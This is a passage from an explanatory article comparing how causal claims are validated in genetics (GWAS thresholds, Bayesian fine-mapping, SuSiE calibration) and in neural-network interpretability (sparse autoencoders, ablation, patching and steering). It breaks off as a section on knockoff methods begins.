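# Validating causal claims in functional genomics and in neural network interpretability

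## The two problems: from association to mechanism in genomes and in networks

Functional genomics is the study of how DNA sequence affects cells and, through them, the body. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers in both fields start with more correlations than they can explain. Geneticists can list the places in the genome where people with a disease tend to differ from people without it. Interpretability researchers can list the internal quantities that rise when a language model refuses a request or recalls a fact. An entry on either list may cause the outcome or only accompany the real cause, and the list alone does not show which.

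### From a DNA variant to a trait

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion chemical letters. A variant is a place where the sequence differs between people, usually by one letter, and the alternative versions are called alleles. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use to make a product, usually a protein. A cell expresses a gene when it makes that product. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, but 99% of the genome encodes no protein (IGVF Consortium, 2024, *Deciphering the impact of genomic variation on function*). Some of the rest consists of regulatory elements, which control how strongly genes are expressed. These include promoters, which sit at the start of their genes, and enhancers, which can be far from the genes they control.

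Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genome, but a liver cell and a neuron use different regulatory elements. *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions* (Gschwind, Mualim and colleagues, 2026) predicted active elements in 1,458 samples covering 369 cell types and tissues. In an average sample, the predicted elements made up only 0.89% of the genome. A variant may therefore have an effect in one cell type and none in another. Even variants in genes that many tissues use can have narrow effects. *Understanding genetic variants in context* (Sinnott-Armstrong, Fields and colleagues) gives the example of inherited variants in the DNA-repair genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers but not others.

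A genome-wide association study (GWAS) scans millions of variants for those whose alleles go with a trait across many people. For each variant the analyst fits a regression of the form

trait = covariates + θ × (copies of one allele, 0, 1 or 2) + noise

and computes a P-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if θ were really zero. The conventional cut-off for one experiment, 0.05, is useless at this scale. A million tests of variants with no effect would yield about 50,000 "hits".

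The standard GWAS threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, trace the figure to Risch and Merikangas, who assumed a study of 100,000 genes with five variants in each and a one-sided test for each of two alleles, or a million tests in all. The gene count was far too high, but later estimates using other methods gave similar thresholds. The International HapMap Consortium counted about 150 effectively independent tests per 500,000 letters of DNA, which gives a threshold of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ when scaled up to the whole genome. Dudbridge and Gusnanto took genotypes from British volunteers, randomly labelled half of them "cases", and looked for associations, which could only be flukes. They repeated this 10,000 times, extrapolated to complete coverage of the genome, and estimated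 about 693,000 effective tests and a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto also explain why such severity is reasonable, using the odds that a hit is real:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (power ÷ false-positive rate)

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which ran an early large GWAS, assumed that the genome has a million independent regions, that ten of them are involved in a disease, and that a study has a 50% chance of detecting a true effect (its power). The odds that a given region is involved are then about 1 to 100,000 before any test. A hit at 5 × 10⁻⁷ raises them to 10 to 1 in favour, but a hit at 0.05 leaves them at 10,000 to 1 against. Before GWAS, researchers tested favourite candidate genes at lenient thresholds, and many of their findings failed to replicate. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold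 for common variant GWAS*, credit the strict GWAS threshold with much of the later improvement in replication. In simulated studies of about 20,000 people, relaxing the threshold to 5 × 10⁻⁷ found more true signals, but 18% of the additional hits were false.

The threshold tests only whether an association exists somewhere in a region, not which variant is responsible. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants are inherited together. The resulting correlation is called linkage disequilibrium (LD). If one variant in a stretch affects a disease, its harmless neighbours look associated too. Because of LD, Dudbridge and Gusnanto's 359,491 markers amounted to only about 228,000 independent tests. LD patterns also differ between populations, so *Role of Sex on the Genetic Susceptibility to Childhood Asthma* recalculated the threshold for Latino and African American participants.

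The public GWAS Catalog now holds more than a million curated associations, according to its *Catalog summary* page. Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, processed 100,526 studies and grouped their disease signals into 20,041 independent clusters. In 28% of the clusters, separate analyses had ranked different variants highest, probably because of linkage disequilibrium (LD).

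Most of these variants do not change a protein. *Functional Annotation of GWAS Loci Using Public Transcriptome and Epigenome Datasets* reports that well under 5% of significant disease-associated variants fall in protein-coding sequence, which makes up about 1.5% of the genome. Noncoding variants can still lie inside genes, because genes contain long stretches that do not encode protein. Tsepilov and colleagues place 63% of GWAS variation either inside a gene or among variants that alter a protein, so the common summary that "most hits lie outside genes" is wrong, or at least loose. Wherever a noncoding variant lies, we cannot tell from the variant alone what it acts on.

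The usual hypothesis is that such a variant changes the activity of a regulatory element, the element changes the expression of a gene, the gene shifts a gene programme (a set of genes whose expression rises and falls together), and the programme affects the trait. A GWAS shows an association between the variant and the trait. Each step in between needs its own evidence, and evidence for one step does little to support the next.

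Gschwind and colleagues studied the link from element to gene by pooling experiments that covered 10,356 element-gene pairs in one leukaemia cell line. Nearly all the experiments used CRISPR to disable candidate elements in place in the chromosome. Only 471 pairs, under 5%, showed a significant fall in the gene's expression. Correlational shortcuts do poorly at identifying the right gene. One popular method looks for a GWAS signal and a gene-expression signal that appear to share a causal variant. When Tsepilov and colleagues used that overlap alone to name the responsible gene, 65% of the genes the method picked were wrong, and it found only 22% of the right ones. The nearest gene is often a good guess, but it can also be wrong. For one signal in inflammatory bowel disease, Tsepilov and colleagues' combined model picked *MST1*, the third-closest gene, based on several kinds of molecular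 evidence.

Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) illustrate the later links with haemoglobin in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*. They used human genetic data to estimate how losing one working copy of each gene changes the amount of haemoglobin per red blood cell. They took each gene's effect on *HBA1*, a gene for a haemoglobin component, from a screen that had silenced one gene per cell in the same leukaemia line. Among the ten genes with the largest effects on the trait, seven had nominally significant effects on *HBA1*, all in the predicted direction. The same cells revealed little about lymphocyte counts, a trait of a different blood lineage, so evidence for a link depends on the cell type tested. The IGVF Consortium notes that the molecular mechanism is still unknown for most genetic associations with common diseases.

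### From a unit in a network to a behaviour

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Except where noted, the terms below follow *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field.

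An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes at some internal point for a particular input. One neuron's activation might be large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere.

An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a head can copy information from "Mary" to the last position and so raise the probability that the model predicts "Mary" next.

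The residual stream is the running total to which every component adds its output. For layer ℓ,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where the MLP is a block that transforms each position separately. In the example, the head adds its information about "Mary" to the total at the last position, and later layers can read it there.

A feature is a direction or learned unit in the activations that is said to represent something, such as a direction associated with a chat model's refusals. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires a feature to be causally relevant to the concept, so calling something a feature in their sense is already a causal claim. The looser definition is safer when that claim is in dispute.

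Single neurons make poor features because they often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that networks store many more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network meant to separate these features. It rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of learned features, with most of the weights at zero. An SAE trained on one layer of a language model might have a unit that is active only where the text mentions a bridge.

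A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is said to produce a behaviour. In the best-known case, two attention heads together continue a repeated pattern. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in the text, the heads raise the probability of "Potter" after a later "Harry".

Interpretability researchers commonly use three interventions. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. A researcher might replace the name-copying head's output with its average over many texts and measure how far the probability of "Mary" falls. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input. The researcher could take the head's activation from a run on the Mary sentence with "Anna" in place of "Mary", insert it into the original run and see whether the prediction changes to "Anna".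 Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. For example, adding the refusal direction while a chat model processes a harmless request can make the model refuse.

A mechanistic claim about a network also has three links: a unit affects other units, those effects change the output on a given input, and that change accounts for a behaviour across many inputs. The last link is easy to skip. For example, showing that a head supplies "Mary" in one sentence does not show how the model keeps track of people. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-discovery methods explain the choice of a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. An intervention that works on one task or model may also fail on another.

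The match between this chain and the genetic one is only an analogy. A variant or element corresponds roughly to a unit, the genes downstream to other units, and the trait to a behaviour. Cell type corresponds loosely to the kind of input, since a component may matter on some texts and be idle on others. The analogy is weakest at the first step, because geneticists can read DNA sequences and agree on the candidates, whereas interpretability researchers must first choose how to divide the network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the work as decomposing a network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. They argue that neurons, heads and layers are all poor ways to divide it.

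### Four questions about a causal claim

"This part causes that outcome" can mean several things, and an experiment that supports one of them may be silent on the others. Four questions keep them apart:

1. Which of several correlated candidates matters?
2. Can the part produce the effect?
3. Does the intact system rely on the part?
4. By what route does the effect travel?

In a genome, it is hard to tell which variant matters because neighbouring variants are often inherited together, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium (LD). Geneticists address this with fine-mapping, which assigns each neighbouring variant a probability of being causal. In a network, several features may be active on the same texts, and a researcher who examines only one may attribute another feature's effect to it. Statisticians use the term "identification" for cases where the evidence and stated assumptions leave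 only one possible answer.

Some experiments test capacity, meaning whether a part can produce an effect. A reporter assay places a short piece of DNA next to a gene whose output is easy to measure, usually away from the DNA's normal surroundings. Steering is similar, since the researcher adds a chosen direction to a model's activations and observes the output. A positive result from either method leaves open whether the system ever uses that capacity. The DNA may be inactive in its usual place in the chromosome, and the model may never produce such a large change in its activations by itself.

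Experimenters disable a part to learn whether the intact system relies on it. CRISPR interference silences an element in its normal place, and ablation similarly disables a head or a feature. A null result is ambiguous here because other parts may compensate for the loss. Activation patching can test either capacity or reliance. Inserting the "Mary" activation into a run that lacks it tests whether the head can produce the answer, and overwriting that activation in a normal run tests whether the model needs it.

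Route is the hardest of the four to establish. Silencing gene A may change gene B directly or through intermediate genes. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* points out that a standard comparison of expression captures only the total effect. The same problem is easier to see in networks, where a head's output stays in the residual stream and can affect the final prediction both directly and through every later component that reads it. A single ablation score combines the effects of all these paths.

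### Two differences in the starting position

At conception, each parent passes on one of two alleles more or less at random, which gives geneticists some of the randomization an experiment would provide. Because this happens long before most traits develop, a disease cannot change the inherited allele associated with it. The randomization is imperfect. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, and allele frequencies differ between groups of people who also live differently, which is why a GWAS adjusts for ancestry. Still, an association in a careful GWAS usually indicates a cause nearby in the genome. Activations in a neural network are not randomized in this way. The network computes each activation from the input, which also determines thousands of other activations and the output. A feature that is more active on angry messages will correlate with apologetic replies whether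 or not the model uses it to write them. Correlation alone is therefore weaker evidence of cause in a network than in a GWAS.

In experiments, however, interpretability researchers have the advantage. Geneticists cannot observe the same person with and without a change to one letter of DNA, so they compare averages across different people or cells and can miss small effects. For example, the negative results that Gschwind and colleagues compiled come from experiments with good power to detect changes of more than 15–25% in a gene's expression. A researcher with access to a network's weights can rerun the same input, alter one activation, and attribute any difference in the output to that alteration. Sharkey and colleagues describe this degree of access and control as "simply not possible in biological systems". But an exact rerun shows only the effect of one alteration on one input. It does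 not show whether the network would compute anything like the altered activation on its own, or whether the result holds on other inputs.

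## Statistical fine-mapping of correlated variants

Geneticists use fine-mapping to separate the correlated variants behind a GWAS hit. They reanalyse the same data, putting all the variants in a region into one model and computing the probability that each is causal. They then use these probabilities to decide which variants to test in the laboratory, for example with a reporter assay.

### From association scores to probabilities

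The model is a multiple regression,

y = Xb + e

where y holds each person's trait value, X their genotypes (one column per variant), b the variants' effects and e the noise. A variant counts as causal if its entry in b is not zero. Ordinary regression copes badly with nearly identical columns, and genotype data are full of them. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, note that typical studies contain many pairs of variants with correlations above 0.99, or even equal to 1. No regression can separate a perfectly correlated pair, however many people take part.

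Most fine-mapping methods are therefore Bayesian. They start with a prior probability for each possible set of causal variants and update it with the data. *FINEMAP-miss* (Kartau and Pirinen, 2025) describes the calculation for FINEMAP, a widely used program. By default, each of the p variants in a region has a prior probability of 1/p of being causal, so the expected number of causal variants per region is about one before the data are considered. Statisticians call such a prior sparse. In a region of 1,000 variants, adding one more causal variant to a model makes its prior probability about 1,000 times lower, so the larger model ends up more probable only if the data favor it by a factor of more than about 1,000.

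The Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a proposed set of causal variants than no causal variants at all. It depends on the correlations between variants and on their z-scores. A z-score is a variant's estimated effect divided by its standard error, and the GWAS threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a z of about 5.5. If variant j is the only causal one, the FINEMAP formula reduces to

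BF(j) = (1 + nv)^(−1/2) × exp[(z(j)² ÷ 2) × nv ÷ (1 + nv)]

where n is the number of people and v is the prior variance of a causal effect. The fraction nv ÷ (1 + nv) shrinks the evidence slightly and is close to 1 in a large study.

The weight of each set of variants is its Bayes factor times its prior probability. The posterior inclusion probability (PIP) of a variant is the total weight of the sets that include it, divided by the total weight of all sets.

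Suppose a region has two candidates and exactly one is causal. The causal variant has z = 7. Its neighbour does nothing, but the two are correlated at r, so the neighbour's expected z is 7r. With equal priors and no shrinkage, the ratio of the Bayes factors is

exp((49 − 49r²) ÷ 2)

At r = 0.95, the ratio is about 11, and the causal variant's PIP is 11/12, or 0.92. At r = 0.99, the ratio is only 1.6. Doubling the sample size doubles z², which raises the ratio much more at r = 0.95 than at r = 0.99.

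| Correlation with the neighbour | PIP of the causal variant at z = 7 | PIP with twice the sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At r = 0.99, it would take about six times the original sample to reach a PIP of 0.95.

These figures use the neighbour's expected score, but scores vary by chance. When the causal variant has z = 7, the neighbour's z varies around 7r with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). At r = 0.99, the mean is 6.93 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the non-causal neighbour scores higher in about 31% of studies. A geneticist who picked the top hit would choose the wrong variant that often, even though the association itself is not in doubt.

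### Several causal variants: the SuSiE model

When a region contains more than one causal variant, PIPs alone lose information. Wang and colleagues give a toy example with four variants. Variants 1 and 4 affect the trait, variant 2 is an exact copy of 1, and 3 is an exact copy of 4. The elastic net, a standard selection method, picks all four. A Bayesian analysis gives each a PIP of about 0.5, which is accurate but does not show that one causal variant is either 1 or 2 and the other is either 3 or 4.

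Credible sets keep that information. Wang and colleagues define a 95% credible set as a set of variants with at least a 95% probability of containing a causal variant. In the toy example, the correct sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Some earlier researchers wanted a single set containing every causal variant, which Wang and colleagues consider unattainable without strong assumptions because finite data can never rule out a tiny effect. For the same reason, a variant outside every credible set may still be causal.

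Their method is called SuSiE, for "sum of single effects". It writes the effect vector as

b = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L

where each vector on the right has exactly one non-zero entry. Each one represents a single causal variant whose identity is unknown. The analyst chooses L, the maximum number of effects. With L = 1 the problem is easy: run a separate regression for each variant, compute the Bayes factors and convert them to probabilities. Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model*, describe how the fitting procedure reduces larger problems to this one:

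1. Take one effect, and subtract from the trait whatever the other effects currently predict.
2. Fit a single-effect model to the remainder. This gives every variant a probability α of being the one behind that effect.
3. Move to the next effect, and keep cycling until the estimates settle.

Ordinary stepwise selection commits to one variant at each step. SuSiE carries forward the whole distribution over variants, so later passes can revise an early mistake. The result approximates the exact Bayesian answer. A variant's PIP is the probability that at least one of the L effects falls on it, for which *CuGen*, a paper on genomics software, gives the formula

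PIP(j) = 1 − (1 − α₁ⱼ)(1 − α₂ⱼ) … (1 − α_Lⱼ)

To build a credible set for one effect, the analyst ranks the variants by α and adds them in order until the total passes 95%. If L is larger than the number of real signals, the extra effects spread their probability over many unrelated variants and produce meaningless sets. Analysts remove these sets with a purity filter. *Variant selection to maximize variance explained in cis-Mendelian randomization*, for instance, uses a minimum correlation of 0.5 within each set.

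### What the probabilities assume

A PIP is a probability under a model, and the model can be wrong. The model assumes that the causal variant is among those analysed. If that variant is missing, the variants correlated with it share the probability, even though none of them is causal.

Fine-mapping also requires an accurate correlation matrix. Privacy rules restrict access to individual genotypes, so researchers often have only published z-scores and must estimate the correlations from a reference group with similar ancestry. Zou and colleagues show that one "allele flip", where the study and the reference code a variant's two alleles in opposite ways, can spoil the result. Suppose two variants have z-scores of 7 and 6.65 and a true correlation of 0.95, so that one causal variant explains both scores. If a flip changes the correlation to −0.95, a model with one causal variant would predict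 a second score of −6.65, and the model can fit the data only by adding effects that do not exist. Subtler mismatches can also cause errors. Kartau and Pirinen cite a migraine study in which a reference matrix gave accurate results in 24 of 26 regions and failed in the other two.

Finally, the sparse prior assumes that only a few variants in each region affect the trait. Many traits depend on thousands of variants with small effects, so this assumption is doubtful.

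### Checking the probabilities against more data

PIPs are calibrated if, for example, nine in ten variants with a PIP of 0.9 are causal. Researchers can check this directly in simulations, but in real data they rarely know which variants are causal. In *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024) tested calibration without knowing the causal variants. They fine-mapped ten traits, including height and cholesterol, in 366,194 participants of UK Biobank, a large British health study, and again in a random subsample of 100,000. Their replication failure rate is the share of variants with a PIP above 0.9 in the subsample that had a PIP below 0.1 in the full cohort.

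The rate was 15% for SuSiE and 12% for FINEMAP. If the PIPs had been calibrated, only about 2% of these confident calls would have been false.

A failure could also mean that the subsample was right and the full cohort wrong. Cui and colleagues found that the 116 variants that failed to replicate were less often in protein-coding or regulatory DNA than the 703 that replicated, which suggests that many were false positives. They were still in such DNA more often than variants in general, so some were probably causal. Cui and colleagues treat the failure rate as roughly a lower bound on the share of false positives, provided the sparse model holds and the full cohort is large enough. The subsample is part of the full cohort, so a false positive caused by an error that affects both in the same way would count as a successful replication.

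Cui and colleagues then simulated five possible causes. Imputation errors (mistakes in statistically filled-in genotypes), realistic effect sizes and the loss of causal variants to quality filters caused no visible problems. Uncorrected ancestry differences did, but only when they replaced the association method they had used on the real data with a simpler one. The sparse prior was the main cause. When many small effects made up 75% of the genetic contribution to a trait, only about 80% of variants with a PIP of at least 0.9 were causal, compared with an expected 97%. Small effects at several neighbouring variants can together look like one large effect at a non-causal variant.

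The remedy is to include the small effects in the model:

y = X(β + α) + e

Here β is sparse, as before, and α gives every variant a tiny effect drawn from a normal distribution. Cui and colleagues call these tiny effects infinitesimal effects, and they call the new methods SuSiE-inf and FINEMAP-inf. A "causal" variant now means one whose effect stands out from the small effects that every variant may have.

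SuSiE-inf substantially reduced the replication failure rate, though not to the level of ideal simulations, and produced 42% fewer credible sets. *SuSiE 2.0* (McCreight, Cho and colleagues, 2025) adds SuSiE-ash, a compromise for regions that mix strong and moderate effects. According to the software's release notes (Stephens Lab, *News and Updates*), SuSiE-ash's calibration falls between that of SuSiE and the more conservative SuSiE-inf.

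### Studies that pool uneven data

UK Biobank is an easy case because one organisation collected the data in one way. Many of the largest GWAS are meta-analyses, which combine results from separate cohorts that used different genotyping chips, reference panels and definitions of disease. Kanai, Elzur and colleagues (2022) simulated such studies in *Meta-analysis fine-mapping is often miscalibrated at single-variant resolution*. In the simulations where the cohorts differed most, 37% of variants with a PIP above 0.9 were false positives, compared with an expected 2%.

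A common reason fine-mapping goes wrong is that some cohorts lack data on some variants. In the two-variant example at r = 0.95, suppose a third of the participants have no data on the causal variant. Its z-score falls from 7 to about 5.7, while the non-causal neighbour, measured in everyone, stays near 6.65. The standard formula then gives the neighbour a PIP of 0.997. In the simulations, the causal variant and the false positive had different sample sizes in 66% of the regions where fine-mapping went wrong.

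Kanai and colleagues built a check called SLALOM that looks for scores the correlations cannot explain. It takes the variant with the highest PIP as the presumed cause and computes, for every other variant,

T = (z − r × z of the presumed cause)² ÷ (1 − r²)

A large T means that the variant's z is too far from its expected value. SLALOM flags a region as suspicious if a variant with an r² above 0.6 with the presumed cause deviates with a P-value below 10⁻⁴. One flagged region, for a chronic lung disease, contains a variant that alters the protein made by the gene *FCGR3A*. The region's top variant had a z of about 6.7 and a correlation of 0.96 with the protein-altering variant, so the protein-altering variant should have had a z of about 6.5. Its z was only 2.6, mainly because eight of the 17 biobanks had no data on it.

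Kanai and colleagues applied SLALOM to 14 meta-analyses from a global consortium of biobanks and flagged 272 of 407 regions (67%). In 467 older datasets from the GWAS Catalog, they flagged 28% of regions. A flag does not prove that the fine-mapping is wrong, but it is informative. Protein-altering variants are likely to be causal, and among GWAS Catalog regions whose top variant was correlated with one, the protein-altering variant had the highest PIP in 40% of unflagged regions but only 17% of flagged ones.

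SLALOM only detects possible errors, whereas Kartau and Pirinen try to correct the calculation. Their method, FINEMAP-miss, adjusts the expected correlation between two z-scores for the overlap between their samples. They simulated causal variants that were poorly imputed and missing from all but one cohort, and compared their method with ordinary FINEMAP run on filled-in z-scores. With two cohorts and 200,000 people, both methods did well, and the highest PIP of any non-causal variant averaged about 0.05. With ten cohorts and a million people, this average fell to 0.04 under FINEMAP-miss but rose to 0.41 under FINEMAP. A larger sample does not correct a wrong model, and here it came with more confidence in the wrong variants. FINEMAP-miss still needs an accurate correlation matrix and a record of which cohort measured which variant.

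### Using annotations and other populations

When two variants are almost perfectly correlated, association data cannot show which one is causal, but other knowledge might help. Geneticists have annotated much of the genome, marking protein-coding sequence, probable regulatory elements and stretches that have changed little during evolution. A functionally informed prior gives variants in these regions a higher starting probability of being causal. If two candidates fit the data equally well and the prior makes one five times as likely as the other, the likelier variant's PIP rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

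All of that gain comes from the prior, so a bad prior makes the results worse. *Exact association-test distributions for prior-informed stepwise SNP prioritization* (2026) reports a test in which the annotations were deliberately reversed to favour the wrong variants. Accuracy collapsed for methods that took the supplied weights as fixed, while CARMA, which estimates from the data how much the annotations matter, kept most of its accuracy.

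In 2026, Wu, Zheng and colleagues went further in *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants* by fitting the whole genome jointly. Their method estimates the value of each annotation and the spread of effect sizes from all variants, including those in regions below the GWAS threshold. In simulations, its PIPs closely matched the true proportions of causal variants, while SuSiE and FINEMAP were overconfident. For height, its confident findings replicated 8% more often than those of SuSiE-inf and 31% more often than those of FINEMAP in a separate group of 100,000 people. Wu and colleagues also report that their variants fall disproportionately in functionally important DNA, but this is weaker support because the prior already favoured such variants.

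Fine-mapping of 48 traits produced 19,863 credible sets at the 90% level, with a median of five variants each. The sets contain an estimated 0.9% of all causal variants, but these account for about 18% of the heritability that common variants explain. Identifying the variants that account for more than half of that heritability would require an average of about 2 million participants per trait.

Adding people from a population with different correlations can help more than adding people from the same one. Two variants correlated at 0.99 in Europeans might be correlated at only 0.8 in another population. If the causal variant reached just z = 4 in a cohort from that second population, the formula above would give it a PIP of about 0.95, compared with 0.73 from doubling the European sample. Rossen, Shi and colleagues (2026) extended SuSiE to several ancestries and tested the extension in simulations.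 With 36,000 people each of African, Latino and European ancestry, it had more power to identify causal variants than SuSiE had with 109,000 Europeans, and it stayed well calibrated.

### From variants to regulatory elements

The same statistics can apply to other correlated candidates. Biologists can now measure both which stretches of a single cell's DNA are open to regulatory proteins and which genes that cell is expressing. They often search for a gene's enhancers by looking for open stretches, called peaks, whose openness rises and falls with the gene's expression. But the openness of different peaks is also correlated, partly because the same regulatory proteins bind at many sites.

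Dorans and Price (2026), in *Distinguishing causal from tagging enhancers using single-cell multiome data*, examined genes for which CRISPR interference had confirmed one peak as a regulator and found no effect at others. The ineffective peaks were still correlated with the gene, and this correlation was stronger for peaks that were more correlated with the confirmed regulator (r = 0.92). Similarly, non-causal variants in a GWAS can be associated with a trait because they are correlated with a causal variant.

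Dorans and Price then ran SuSiE for each gene with peaks in place of variants, and multiplied each peak's squared correlation with the gene by the peak's PIP. They measured how enriched the high-ranking links were for 448 links confirmed by CRISPR experiments. Average enrichment rose from 1.1-fold to about 2.5-fold for one widely used linking method, and from 2.2-fold to 3.5-fold for another. The gains were smaller when the benchmark was links inferred from genetic effects on expression, and for the second method the versions that assumed a single causal peak did worse than plain correlation. Dorans and Price call the work a proof of concept.

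The causal reading is also weaker here because nothing randomizes which DNA is open in a cell the way inheritance randomizes alleles. Cell state can change both a peak and a gene's expression, and regression on the measured peaks does not remove that influence. Correlated features in a neural network seem closer to this case than to a GWAS, though this comparison is an inference that Dorans and Price do not make.

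### Reporting a set of candidates

The standard emerging from this work is to report a calibrated set of candidates rather than only the top hit. A useful report gives each credible set with its stated coverage, the PIP of every member and the source of the correlation matrix. It also includes a calibration check, such as a replication failure rate or a SLALOM flag, because a stated coverage of 95% is unreliable if the model is wrong. Dorans and Price tested the top-hit approach on regulatory elements by keeping only the most correlated peak for each gene. The links this kept were about as accurate as those from single-cause fine-mapping, but it excluded most of the true links.

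Wu and colleagues analyzed *FTO*, a gene region associated with body weight, where earlier laboratory work had identified the variant rs1421085 as causal. Both SuSiE-inf and the genome-wide method put this variant in a credible set of five, all with an r² of at least 0.997. SuSiE-inf ranked a different variant first. The genome-wide method ranked rs1421085 first, probably because that stretch of DNA is similar across species, but gave it a PIP of only 0.47. A laboratory that tested all five variants from either method would have found the causal one, but testing only SuSiE-inf's top-ranked variant would have missed it.

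## Correlational evidence about features

Interpretability researchers usually find features much as geneticists find GWAS hits. They run a model on many texts, record how active each SAE feature is, and rank the features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes the usual scores. Some researchers use the correlation between a feature's activity and the behaviour, and others use the class-mean difference (the feature's average activity on texts with the behaviour minus its average on texts without it). Others fit a probe, a simple model such as a linear regression that predicts the behaviour from the activations. For a single feature, these scores contain much the same information, because rescaling turns a correlation, or a class-mean difference for a yes-or-no behaviour, into a probe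 coefficient.

Features that are active on the same texts all score well, as neighbouring variants do in a GWAS. In genetics, fine-mapping tries to separate such variants. It relies on a fixed list of variants that usually includes the causal one, and on inheritance, which makes the alleles close to random. An analyst could put every SAE feature into one SuSiE model and report a PIP for each, but SAE features have neither of these advantages.

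### A list of candidates that depends on the settings

Researchers call the units of an SAE latents, to distinguish them from whatever features the network itself represents. Together the latents form a dictionary, and whoever trains the SAE chooses its size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the error in reconstructing the activations. Latents that pointed in a new direction tended to reduce the error, because they added information the smaller dictionary had missed. Latents with a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to increase it, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

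However, a larger dictionary can replace simple latents with compound ones. Leask and colleagues trained one SAE on the latents of another and found that many of them split into simpler parts, such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" for an "Einstein" latent. The sparsity penalty encourages such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one per combination, uses only one, so it is sparser even though it has no latent for "blue".

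If later layers use only the colour, the six-latent dictionary contains the cause, while the nine-latent dictionary divides it among three latents. A PIP from fine-mapping would therefore apply to only one dictionary, and a different training choice would give a different list of candidates. In genetics, by contrast, adding variants to an analysis does not change the existing ones.

Correlation between features can also corrupt an SAE's latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this in *Feature Hedging*, using toy models whose true features they knew. In the simplest, an SAE with one latent had to represent two features. When the features were independent, the latent matched the first, more common one. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the latent mixed in some of the second. When the two tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount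 of the second. A stronger sparsity penalty could prevent the mixing when the features were positively correlated but could still occur separately. It could not prevent it when the second occurred only with the first, or when the two tended not to occur together.

The SAE mixes correlated features in one latent because it is trained to minimize reconstruction error, an effect Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. In one of their examples, a parent feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with a child feature on another 10%. A latent that points exactly at the parent misses the child every time, for an average squared error of 0.1. With no bias term, the best single direction leans about 17 degrees towards the child and cuts the error to about 0.07, so training favours this mixture over the parent's exact direction.

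Hedging also appeared in SAEs trained on real language models. Researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how much further the old latents shifted along the new latents' directions than along random ones. Hedging fell sharply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but no SAE reached zero. Wider dictionaries bring a different problem, called feature absorption. For example, a latent for American cities may stop responding to New York and Detroit once those cities have their own latents.

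An SAE can also learn the wrong features if its sparsity is set badly. Researchers commonly treat L0, the average number of latents active on an input, as a matter of preference. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a toy model with five features, two of them active on average, in which one feature was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started an SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each came to include part of the feature correlated with them all.

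In a larger toy model with 50 features, the true L0 was 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. They conclude that the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low.

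These toy models rest on the assumption that a network stores separate features as distinct directions, which nobody can check directly in a large model. Results from real SAEs give it some support. In the toy models, the average similarity between latents was lowest at the true L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the same measure to SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2b, similarity was lowest at the L0 where probes on the latents performed best.

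Variants in LD are still separate letters of DNA, so researchers can edit one without changing the others. But if an SAE latent contains part of a correlated feature, editing the latent changes both that feature and the one the latent is meant to represent. A better statistical model of the latents cannot separate the two features, because they were mixed before the analysis.

### Knockoffs: a method from statistical genetics

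Even with a sound dictionary, a search over thousands of latents at a lenient cut-off will produce false hits, as it would in a GWAS. A stricter cut-off guards against chance hits, but it can still admit latents that correlate with a behaviour without causing it. *Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome* points out that in large GWAS samples most variants are correlated with a complex trait, although only a fraction may affect it. The same is probably true of latents and behaviours.

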